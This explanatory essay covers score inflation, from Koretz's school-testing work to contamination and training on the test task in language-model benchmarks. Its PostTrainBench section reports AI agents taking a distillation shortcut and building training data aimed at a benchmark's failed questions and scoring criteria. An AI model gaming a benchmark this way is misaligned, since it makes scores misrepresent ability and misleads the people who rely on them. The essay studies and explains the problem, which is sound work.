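# Proxy measures and the breadth of training: when a rising test score shows a rising ability

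## What a proxy measure is and when its score is informative

The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators of general school achievement when teachers aim at general competence. When teachers aim at the scores instead, he wrote, the tests lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who were behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they turned out to have been teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

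A proxy measure, such as an achievement test, is a test or indicator whose score stands in for an ability that is hard to measure directly. The ability being estimated, such as mathematical competence or programming skill, is the goal ability. An examiner cannot watch a pupil do all the mathematics she will ever need, so the examiner sets thirty questions and uses her answers to estimate how she would do on the rest. This usually works well enough, but whether it still works after the pupil has studied for the exam depends on how she studied.

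In general, a gain on a proxy measure is evidence of a gain in the goal ability only if the training behind it was broad relative to that ability. Training is broader the more it covers of the range of tasks that make up the goal ability. Narrow training concentrates on the kinds of task in the test. Breadth depends on the goal, so a term of algebra is broad training if the goal ability is algebra but narrow training if it is mathematics.

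### Forty words out of eleven thousand

In *Measuring Up*, Daniel Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with strong vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. "Siliculose", which almost nobody knows, and "bath", which everybody knows, wouldn't help the publisher tell applicants apart. The publisher needs words like "feckless", which only some applicants know. If another examiner replaces "feckless" with an equally hard word, a few applicants' scores rise or fall, but the average stays the same. These changes in individual scores are measurement error, and a test with little of it is reliable. A reliable test can still mislead, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high every morning.

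A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008). A test of forty words can stand in for a test of all of them because a student who knows most of the tested words probably knows most other words of the same difficulty, though training can make this untrue.

Koretz supposes that he gets hold of the list, stops every applicant on the way to the test and teaches them the 40 words. A student who already knew 20 of them would double her score, but her vocabulary would grow by less than 0.2 per cent. If she had instead spent the year reading and gone from 20 to 30, the gain would have been half the size but much better evidence that her vocabulary had grown, because nobody would have picked those ten words for her and they would have been a fair sample of all the words she had learned.

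The student who learned the list has an inflated score. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that comes without a matching gain in the goal ability. It comes in degrees, since much preparation produces both some real learning and some inflation. It can occur even when the test has no fault, as here, where the 40 words were good ones.

People read a high test score as evidence about the whole subject, so the material that lessons drop matters as much as the material they keep. Defenders of teaching to the test often overlook this. They argue that if the test covers important things, pupils who study for it will learn important things. Koretz heard a school principal make this argument and called it nonsense, though the principal was probably right that her pupils had learned something important.

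Narrow training can make test scores misleading in different ways. When teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones, which Koretz calls reallocation, pupils do know the tested topics but are weaker elsewhere than their scores suggest. Coaching can be worse, because it can make scores misleading even on the tested topics. A pupil who learns to answer multiple-choice questions by crossing out the wrong options may know less about equations than her score on the equation questions implies, since the trick fails when there are no options to cross out. A test on the neglected topics would reveal the reallocation, and a test on the same topics with written answers would reveal the coaching.

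A narrowly trained pupil's higher score can still reflect a wider gain if her training transfers, meaning that she also improves on tasks she did not practise. In an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Koretz borrows a phrase from Audrey Qualls to say that a pupil who has really improved can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". The case for a wider gain depends less on transfer after broad training, because the pupil has already practised most of what the goal ability consists of. After narrow training, it depends almost entirely on transfer, so we need evidence that transfer took place.

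Psychologists use the term construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in the 1950s, for how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular ability. Koretz insists that validity is a property of the interpretation, not of the test itself. A good end-of-course statistics exam may support the conclusion that a student knows basic statistics but give very weak support to the conclusion that she is good at mathematics. Construct validity can therefore fall when test-takers start preparing differently, even if the questions stay the same. One way to check is to see whether the results agree with those of a second test of the same goal ability that the training did not target.

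### How the principle differs from Goodhart's law

Much of this may sound like Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for measures of the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the ones the banks had relied on broke down most. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once policymakers try to use it for control. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases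 to be a good measure.

Campbell's law says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. Campbell described police departments that delayed recording some complaints until they had solved them, because their superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. This example involves no training. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are about pressure on a measure, whereas the principle about breadth is about what the training covered.

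Pressure and narrow training often go together, as they did in Texarkana, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the magazine publisher announces that vocabulary will decide who gets the job, and on the morning of the test draws 40 fresh words at random from a very long list. The score is now a target, but it remains informative because the only way to raise it is to learn many words. Koretz told Eduwonkette that real tests, however, are usually predictable in their content, format, style or scoring, and that this predictability makes inflation possible. Examiners can make tests less predictable, but it is hard to write one that nobody can prepare for narrowly.

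A score can also lose its meaning when nobody set out to game it. A teacher may choose a workbook because she likes it, and if its exercises happen to resemble the exam's, her pupils' scores will rise by more than their mathematical ability does. Even where pressure plays a part, it can be slight. Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that formal rewards and sanctions are unnecessary, and that it is enough for teachers to think the scores are what will matter for them. Ruling out cheating is therefore not enough to show that a gain is real, because an honest teacher's pupils can have inflated scores too.

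### Benchmarks and the training of language models

In artificial intelligence, the usual proxy measure is a benchmark, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Many of these systems are language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step to improve the output by some standard.

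Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of general text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. They also use reinforcement learning in task environments, which are software settings where the model can attempt a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and see the results of its actions. A scoring procedure, often an automatic check, grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high grades more likely.

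General text in the training data covers a wide range of subjects, but it can also include a benchmark's own questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are as broad or as narrow as the developer makes them. A developer can train a model on thousands of practice tasks written in the style of a benchmark without copying any of its questions. This is called training on the test task, and it is like a student practicing with a workbook that resembles the exam.

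Benchmarks also have the sampling problem that Koretz describes in schools, sometimes in a more severe form. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that a benchmark meant to track something as broad as engineering or mathematical ability often consists of much simpler tasks and leaves out important parts of the real work. Even if the benchmark samples those simpler tasks fairly, its score is a poor guide to ability at the whole job.

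Even broad training does not guarantee an informative score. PostTrainBench is a benchmark on which AI agents have to improve another model by training it further. shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, reports that much of an agent's success there comes from distillation, which means finding a recent, stronger model and training on the records of its work. The two models with the best results at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most of their runs. A developer who wants to improve the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to copy from, so a high score is weak evidence about that kind of research. The problem is that the task permits this shortcut, which even an agent with the broadest training could take. The principle includes "only if" because breadth removes just one of the ways a score can mislead.

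### Where the principle may be too strong

The harder challenge comes from cases in which training was narrow and the score seems informative anyway. There are at least three.

Sometimes the test is itself the goal. Koretz mentions a teacher who wants to know whether her class has learned this week's list of words. She draws no conclusion about their vocabularies in general, and she is delighted if they all get full marks after drilling the list. This is consistent with the principle, because the goal ability is limited to what the test covers and the drilling covers all of it. But it shows that practising the test doesn't always spoil the score. This reasoning can be abused. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which is hard to accept because their job was to help children catch up at school.

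Practice may also transfer fully, so that training on a few tasks improves the whole ability. This would be a true counterexample. There is some reason to take it seriously for AI systems, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability score, and finds that this score predicts models' results on the separate benchmarks very well. Full transfer would produce this pattern, but so would training each new model on many kinds of task at once, or building larger models that are better at most things. To tell these explanations apart, we have to know what a model was trained on and test it on something else.

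In the remaining case, every candidate has had the same narrow training. Their gains may all be inflated, but the differences between them may still be informative. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) observe that released models have had different amounts of preparation for any given benchmark, and that benchmarks of similar skills often rank them in contradictory orders. As a remedy, they examine giving every model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before the comparison, across 24 benchmarks and 61 models.

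Giving everyone the same preparation does not guarantee an informative ranking, however. In Koretz's story, every applicant got the same lesson on the 40 words, which ruined the ranking because the test now picked out the people who had paid attention to the lesson. Yet Koretz also thinks it worth showing young children how to fill in a machine-readable answer sheet before their first such test, since otherwise some will lose marks for reasons unrelated to what they know. Both kinds of preparation are narrow and given equally to everyone, but the lesson teaches the knowledge that the test was sampling, while the answer-sheet practice removes an unrelated obstacle. Fine-tuning on a type of task could do some of both.

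## How the breadth of training changes the meaning of a gain

Suppose a goal ability consists of 100 equally important types of task, and a test covers 10 of them. A learner starts at 50 per cent on every type, so her test score and her goal ability are both 50 per cent. Her tutor drills her only on the 10 tested types until her test score reaches 90 per cent. If none of this practice transfers, she is still at 50 per cent on the other 90 types, so her goal ability is (10 × 90 + 90 × 50) ÷ 100, or 54 per cent.

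The tutor added 40 points on each of ten types, 400 in total. Another tutor might spread 400 points over all 100 types, four points on each. That tutor's learner would have a test score and a goal ability of 54 per cent. The two learners would be equally able, but someone who saw only their scores would think the drilling had worked ten times as well as the broad teaching.

The drilled learner's goal ability rises more if her practice transfers to types she hasn't practised. If she improves half as much on each of those 90 types as on the practised ones, her score on them rises to 70 per cent and her goal ability reaches 72 per cent. Her test score has then risen by 40 points and her goal ability by 22.

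| Training | Test score | Goal ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Ten tested types, no transfer | 90% | 54% |
| All 100 types, same total improvement | 54% | 54% |
| Ten tested types, half transfer | 90% | 72% |
| Ten tested types, full transfer | 90% | 90% |

### Breadth, test coverage and transfer

A short formula covers all these cases. Let b be the share of the goal ability's task types that the training covered, and p the share of the test's task types that it covered. Let t be the gain on an unpractised type as a fraction of the gain on a practised one. Then

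gain in goal ability ÷ gain on test = [b + t(1 − b)] ÷ [p + t(1 − p)].

For the drilled learner, b is 0.1 and p is 1. The ratio is 0.1 without transfer, which gives 4 points out of 40, and 0.55 with half transfer, which gives 22.

The ratio is also 1 whenever b equals p, however narrow the training was, because inflation comes from training that covers more of the test than of the goal ability. A learner who picks ten types to practise without knowing what is on the test will on average practise one of the ten tested types. Her expected gain on the test is four points, the same as her gain in the goal ability. Her actual result could easily mislead, since about one time in three the test will contain none of her ten types and her score will not rise. But this is equally likely whether or not anyone wants a high score, and the errors cancel over many such learners.

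Breadth still matters, because an outsider often can't tell how far the training and the test overlapped. Since p can't be more than 1, the goal ability must have gained at least b + t(1 − b) times as much as the test score. If the training covered 90 of the 100 types, the goal ability gained at least nine tenths as much as the score, whichever types the test contains. If it covered only ten, that minimum falls to one tenth unless the training transfers to the other types.

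The more types of question a test covers, the more broadly a tutor has to train the learner to raise the score. If the test had 50 types on it, the tutor would have to drill all 50 to reach a score of 90 per cent, and the learner's goal ability would be 70 per cent even without transfer. School exams vary a good deal in coverage. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that over three years New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered 58 per cent of the state's standards, its official list of what pupils should learn. The Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90 per cent. In the invented example, a learner who scored 90 per cent would have a goal ability of about 73 per cent with New York's coverage and 86 per cent with Massachusetts's. The real gap between score and goal ability could be larger, because tests give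 some standards far more marks than others.

Koretz allows for this by giving everything that affects performance two weights. The test weight is how much it affects the score, and the inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. New York tested one algebra standard, on the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, six times in four years. It never tested another, on representing numerical information in several ways, although nothing in the curriculum suggested that this standard mattered less. The inflation in a gain is found by multiplying the improvement on each type by the difference between its test weight and its inference weight, then adding the results. Each type that the tutor drilled has a test weight of 0.10 and an inference weight of 0.01, so the inflation is 10 × 0.09 × 40, or 36 points.

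The example assumes that the learner gets no worse at anything, which makes drilling look better than it would in a real school. If the extra practice replaced other lessons and she slipped by five points on each of the 90 untested types, her goal ability would end at 49.5 per cent, slightly lower than it began, even though her test score would still be 90 per cent.

Transfer is also unlikely to be uniform, because practice usually helps more with similar tasks than with distant ones. A figure like "half" can therefore only be an average. And 40 points on one type may not take the same effort as four points on each of ten. More basically, abilities don't come divided into 100 separate types. The picture does have a precedent in psychology. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes a leading theory of human abilities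 that treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrower tasks. But an average can hide a weakness in one task that causes failure at the whole job. For example, a programmer who writes excellent repairs but can't find the fault won't fix many programs.

### Skill that is useful only on the test

A simpler way to describe the problem is to write a test score as

S = G + T,

where G is the goal ability and T is the contribution of skill that is useful only on this test. T can come from a trick. Koretz mentions a test-preparation book that advised pupils to memorise common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5, which gets the marks without any grasp of the theorem. It can also stand for the excess that comes from real but narrow skill, as with the drilled learner, whose score of 90 consists of a G of 54 and a T of 36.

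Learner C has a G of 60 and no test-specific skill, so she scores 60. Learner D has a G of 50 and a T of 20, so he scores 70 and looks better, though his goal ability is lower. If C then gets the same preparation D had, and it helps her as much, she scores 80 and he still scores 70. Their order reverses although neither has improved at the goal ability. This is the reasoning behind giving every language model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

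Equal preparation corrects the comparison but leaves both scores 20 points too high. Koretz similarly argues that inflation would not bias a ranking of teachers if it were the same for all of them. But his own research suggests that inflation varies systematically between schools and between groups of pupils, so we can't assume that it cancels out.

### Why a high correlation can go with a misleading gain

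People often defend a test by pointing out that its scores correlate with the ability in question. Suppose G and T vary independently across a group of learners, with standard deviations σG and σT. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely values are spread around their average.) The covariance of S with G is then σG², because T contributes nothing to it, and the standard deviation of S is √(σG² + σT²). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

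correlation of S with G = σG ÷ √(σG² + σT²).

If σG is 10 and σT is 3, the correlation is about 0.96, and the test looks excellent. If σT rises to 20, the correlation falls to about 0.45, and many of the highest scorers are simply the best prepared.

The correlation of 0.96 was measured among learners who had much the same preparation. Among them, someone who scores ten points above another has, on the best straight-line estimate, about nine points more of the goal ability. The drilled learner gained only four points of ability with her 40-point rise in score, whereas the same estimate would predict about 37. Her drilling raised T by 36 points, twelve times the standard deviation of T in that group. Nobody in the group was remotely like her, so the correlation was never evidence about what drilling does.

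The formula does not include the average of T, so if every learner gains exactly 20 points of test-specific skill, every score is 20 points too high but the correlation does not change. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, that continued use of a test will tend to weaken its correlation with the ability it is meant to indicate. On this model, the correlation weakens if preparation becomes more uneven, but it would not reveal the inflation in a school system that coaches everyone equally. Koretz cites a case in which the correlation between a high-stakes test and a second test stayed stable despite severe score inflation.

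Ordinary checks on a test can therefore miss the problem. Test developers usually collect their evidence before anyone has a strong reason to teach to the test, and most of it consists of correlations at a single time. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that traditional validation was inadequate for judging gains on high-stakes tests and that gains needed their own validation method.

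Language models add a further complication because researchers often compare models of very different sizes. A σT of 20 gave a correlation of 0.45 when σG was 10, but if σG is 40 the correlation is 0.89. Test-specific skill varies as much as before, but it accounts for a smaller share of the variation in scores because general ability varies more. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, those abilities are often stand-ins for model size. A high correlation across small and large models may mostly reflect large models being better at nearly everything. It is poor evidence about whether a model that stayed the same size gained general ability when fine-tuning raised its score by 20 points.

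Kearns also suggests that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This is right when their errors are independent, such as occasional mistakes in the answer keys. It works less well for T, because a developer who trains a model on competition-style mathematics problems may raise its score on every benchmark that uses them, and averaging those benchmarks won't remove the inflation.

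The assumption that G and T are independent is also a simplification, and a fairly important one. Able learners may pick up test skills faster, which would raise the correlation between G and T. Schools may instead give the most coaching to the weakest pupils, which would lower it. If σG is 10 and σT is 20, a correlation of −0.5 between G and T would reduce the correlation between the score and the goal ability to zero. Adding G and T is also an approximation, since a trick for eliminating wrong answers helps little when a pupil already knows the right one.

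### How unfamiliarity understates ability

T can also be negative. Learner E has a G of 70, but she has never seen a test in this format and loses 15 points because she is confused about what she is supposed to do. She scores 55, below both C and D, although she is the most able of the three. After an hour's explanation of the format, she scores 70. The 15-point gain is not evidence that her goal ability has improved, but it makes her score an accurate measure of that ability.

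Narrow preparation can therefore make a score more or less accurate, depending on whether it moves T towards or away from zero. Showing young children how to fill in an answer sheet, for example, moves T towards zero. But we can't tell from a score alone how much of it comes from G and how much from T. E's 55 could equally have belonged to someone with a G of 55 and no test-specific skill, or a G of 35 and a T of 20. A low score is likewise weak evidence that a language model lacks the ability if the model has met nothing like the test before.

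Psychologists have names for both faults in these examples. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, as the ten-type test leaves out 90 types. Construct irrelevance means that something outside the ability affects the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out that construct irrelevance is particularly hard to detect because the outside factor may raise or lower the score.

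### What it takes to infer an ability from a benchmark score

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity theory, the study of what justifies a conclusion drawn from a test score, to AI benchmarks. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that anyone drawing the conclusion should state these and look for evidence for and against them. They divide the inference from a score to a general ability into smaller inferences and give conditions sufficient to justify each one.

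| Inference | Conditions | Effect of narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: from these questions to new ones of the same kind | The questions are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them | Contamination breaks the independence condition; practice on similar questions need not |
| Extrapolation: from this benchmark to other relevant ones | Performance holds up on related problems and data; the score is informative about results under other scoring rules | Without enough transfer, performance does not hold up |
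| Conceptualisation: from the benchmarks to the task itself | The problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the scoring rule reflects success | The design of the test is unchanged, but the inference needs good results across benchmarks |

The drilled learner shows why it helps to separate these steps. If her tutor used practice questions and never saw the real ones, her 90 per cent is a fair estimate of how she would do on new questions of the same ten types, so generalisation succeeds. But she would score only 50 per cent on a test of ten of the other types, so extrapolation fails. A developer who shows that none of a benchmark's questions were in the training data has answered the worry about generalisation but not the one about extrapolation.

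The ten types are as good or bad a selection from the 100 after the drilling as they were before it, but performance on them no longer represents performance on the rest. The validity theorist Michael Kane compared the steps of an argument from test scores to ability to the spans of a bridge. If extrapolation from the ten types to the rest fails, the whole argument fails, even if the test is well designed.

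Test scores can rank models correctly even when they misstate how able each model is. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. When researchers tried 16 models trained on ImageNet on other image-classification tasks, the models kept almost the same order. Other studies, however, found that small changes to the images could lower scores drastically. This is roughly what we would expect if the models' preparation had inflated their scores by similar amounts, though other explanations are possible. The evidence supports ranking such models by how well they classify images, but not treating a model's ImageNet error rate as its error rate for images in general.

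Measuring an ability such as reasoning requires more than this, because it is less clear what would count as having it. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that researchers need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, and test data that sample the behaviour the theory associates with it. Freiesleben favours an approach Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, which defines an ability by its network of relations to tasks and other abilities. If the theory links reasoning to working memory, then scores for the two should correlate across models, and reasoning scores should not correlate with scores for abilities that are unrelated to reasoning under the theory.

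This is a sensible way to work out what a benchmark measures, but it can miss gains that come from narrow training. If every developer trains on the same kind of reasoning puzzle, reasoning scores can all rise together and leave the expected correlations intact. Freiesleben says that a model with extremely high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores would show a conflict between theory and data, so his approach can catch some cases by comparing score levels. It would catch more if researchers also routinely compared the size of gains across tests.

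He also warns that a test which works for people may not work for language models, because some validity conditions depend on who takes it. For instance, a model's training data may contain a published intelligence test. The same caution applies to two people, or two models, with different training. In such cases, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise limiting the claim to what the evidence supports. The drilled learner's tutor can say that the learner gets 90 per cent of questions right on ten types of task, but should test her on some of the other 90 types before claiming more.

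## Finding out how closely the training resembled the test

The drilled learner's tutor knows which ten types of task she practised, but someone who reads that a school's results have gone up, or that a new language model beats the old one at mathematics, usually has to find out what the training covered. It helps to start by describing the supposedly improved ability precisely enough to name a few tasks that belong to it but aren't on the test. The next step is to ask what the learner practised between the lower score and the higher one, how those tasks were chosen, and whether the test influenced the choice.

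### Writing down the ability

Benchmark designers often lack a widely accepted definition of the ability they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The designers of 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks defined the ability, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested because the term, such as "harmlessness", has several possible meanings or no clear one. That leaves about 41 per cent of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed.

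These percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. One expert did the main reading of each article, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

A vague claim makes the later questions impossible to answer, because nobody can judge whether practice was broad relative to an undefined ability. GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, is a fairly clear example. Its designers describe it as grade-school mathematics that is useful for probing informal reasoning. A model that has practised thousands of varied word problems has had broad training for school arithmetic but narrow training for reasoning. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of arithmetic but want more care when people treat the result as evidence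 of logical reasoning. They also mention AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't predict how a model will perform with larger ones. A claim that the model is better at mathematics might have to be narrowed to "better at competition problems with convenient numbers".

### A scale of resemblance

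Practice can resemble a test question to different degrees. The question might be an exam problem that asks how high a five-metre ladder reaches up a wall when its foot is three metres away. For a language model, it might be an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming exercises, that asks for a function that flattens a nested list (turns a list containing other lists into one plain list).

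| What the learner practised | The ladder question | The list question |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions | The ladder question itself | The MBPP question, copied from a website |
| Reworded questions | A five-metre rope running from the top of a pole to a peg three metres away | A documented function that does the same job under another name |
| The same format and question type | Other word problems about right-angled triangles | Thousands of other short Python exercises with automatic marking |
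| The same subject | Geometry lessons, including proofs | Python manuals and work on real programs |
| General training | All her schoolwork | A large sample of the web |

The top two rows are contamination, where the training data contain the test's questions or answers, word for word or reworded. The middle row is training on the test task. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used that name in a 2024 paper, where they argued that it distorts comparisons between models.

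Most learners have had training from several rows. To judge a gain, we need to know which rows the learner had more training from between the two scores. If the new version of a model differs from the old one only by a month of fine-tuning on Python exercises, its extensive general training can't explain the improvement, although it may have helped the model learn from the exercises.

Leaking some of a test's questions can have the same effect as training on the test task for the rest. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split the questions of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, in half. They fine-tuned a model called Olmo 3 on one half, with worked solutions that a stronger model had written. Its score on the other half rose from 66 to 87 per cent, about the same as its score on the half it had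 trained on. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions of the puzzles worked equally well. The model can't have been recalling answers to questions it had not seen, so it had learned something about solving this kind of puzzle. An evaluator who discovered such a leak and deleted the leaked questions would still have an inflated score.

Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. Exact copies of MBPP questions raised the score by about 17 points on the practised half and by only two on the other half, which is within the margin of error. Reworded copies raised the score by nine points on the practised half and seven on the other. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewordings barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score. The scale therefore indicates how training might have inflated a score, but not by how much.

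Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on texts that were close to the test questions in content without duplicating them, and its scores didn't improve substantially. This doesn't show that practising similar material is harmless. For MuSR, they had found nothing in the training data that resembled its puzzles, so even the closest texts were not very close. The experiment is therefore little help in predicting how training on thousands of new MuSR-style puzzles would have affected the scores.

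### How a benchmark shapes training

Test questions get into training most directly as text. People copy published questions onto websites and into other datasets, and developers then collect them for pretraining. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, call contamination "basically inevitable" even if nobody trains on a test deliberately, because the data are too large to clean thoroughly. Designers add to the problem when they reuse data from earlier benchmarks, as they did in 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks in the 2025 review, so a new benchmark may contain questions that have been on the web for years.

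Developers can also add question-and-answer material on purpose. Spiesberger and colleagues note that many now reword existing data in bulk, which may include test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also cites research showing that a dataset built from a benchmark can bring the benchmark's content into training without matching any question exactly.

Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose training data outsiders can check for test questions, because its developers publish that data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. They found reworded versions of every MBPP question and of about 76 per cent of the problems in a benchmark drawn from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test in the reinforcement learning data. The developers had been reporting ZebraLogic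 scores and have since corrected the error.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems, because broad training would partly account for duplicates of every question in a test of elementary tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even when the example is more general. Flattening a list, for instance, is a standard exercise that anyone who had learned Python broadly would have met. Broad training does not explain the copied ZebraLogic puzzles.

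A benchmark can also influence training without any of its questions entering the data. A developer might train several small models on different mixtures of code, mathematics and ordinary prose, then use the mixture with the best benchmark scores for the large model. Suppose twenty mixtures are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, depending on which questions the benchmark happens to include. The highest-scoring mixture will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level. Testing on new questions would expose this luck, but not an advantage gained from including more exercises in the benchmark's style, since that advantage carries over to new questions of the same type.

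Bean and colleagues describe the same process for methods. Researchers who keep trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark develop techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. Bean and colleagues regard this as effectively contamination, although every researcher may have acted in good faith.

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents train another model and leave records of their work, which makes this sort of tailoring unusually easy to see. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single processor. It may run the evaluation and try again, but it may not train on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 checked which questions its model had got wrong on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, and generated training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria for a test of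 health advice and wrote examples to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. On the scale above, both cases look more like training on the test task, and a human team that studies its model's mistakes and collects more data to address them is doing something fairly similar.

Training for a single test can be very effective at raising its score. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 per cent on BFCL, while Google's own trained version scores 67 per cent. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was training its model for general use, whereas the agent trained only for this test and produced a less general model.

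### Practice environments and the two programmers

A test can also influence training through reinforcement learning, because people choose which task environments to build. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the AI company SSI, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He found it hard to reconcile the models' results on difficult evaluations with their much smaller economic impact. He also described a model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

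Sutskever said that developers don't have to choose data for pretraining because they use all of it. For reinforcement learning, they have to choose what to train on, and he thinks they take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps inadvertently, because they want the model to look good at release. If models also transfer poorly from what they have practised to other tasks, this could explain much of the gap between test results and real work.

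Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more so, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

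This is informed opinion. Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies, and he gave no measurements. He also offered a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever replied that some people have "it", and that he had known such a student when he was an undergraduate. That doesn't settle the question. Anyone who does really well after 100 hours must already have had a lot of talent or years of related work behind them, which is why we expect them to have the better career. The story shows that a high score after little practice is stronger evidence of wide ability than the same score after a lot, but not that the first student's extra 9,900 hours failed to transfer. Patel also suggested that pretraining might resemble the 10,000 hours, because the text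 might already contain the practice. In that case, a developer who used very little reinforcement learning on competition problems could still have a model like the first student.

Some researchers openly build practice environments for a known kind of test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a system that produces large numbers of model-training tasks, the kind of work PostTrainBench tests, so that a model can learn from records of agents doing them. This is not improper, but it changes what a higher PostTrainBench score would mean.

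*GDPevo* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, where the same problem arises in choosing the training tasks. According to the paper, if those tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, a gain may only reflect reuse of a template. If they are unrelated to the test, the absence of a gain doesn't show that the agent can't learn. The benchmark therefore specifies which scored points the training prepares the agent for and what changes at test time. It would help if developers published the same information about their models.

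### What a decontamination check can rule out

Developers often say they have decontaminated their training data. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they did this. They built 1,535 practice tasks for terminal agents, which are language models that work by typing commands into a computer. They then compared the task descriptions with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmark tests, or about five million possible pairs.

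They first looked for any run of 13 or 14 consecutive words that a practice task shared with a test item, and found none. Next they searched for pairs with shorter phrases or distinctive words in common. The closest pair shared only about 0.6 per cent of the five-word phrases that occurred in either text. Finally, they had a language model check the 190 pairs from these searches for copies, light rewordings and identical problems with the names changed, and it flagged none.

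This is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against thorough rewording, because the language model only read pairs that already shared words. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the reworded questions they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them. Zou and colleagues' final reading should catch more than those filters did, but only among the pairs that reach it.

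The check was not meant to detect training on the test task. Zou and colleagues state that shared tools, subject knowledge, terminology and common work patterns do not count as contamination. That rule is reasonable, but here it leaves out much of the similarity between the training and the test. They cite the designers of Terminal-Bench, one of their main benchmarks, for the format of their practice tasks. They also recorded the practice in Terminus2, the software their model later used to take Terminal-Bench. After fine-tuning, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from about 47 to 61 per cent.

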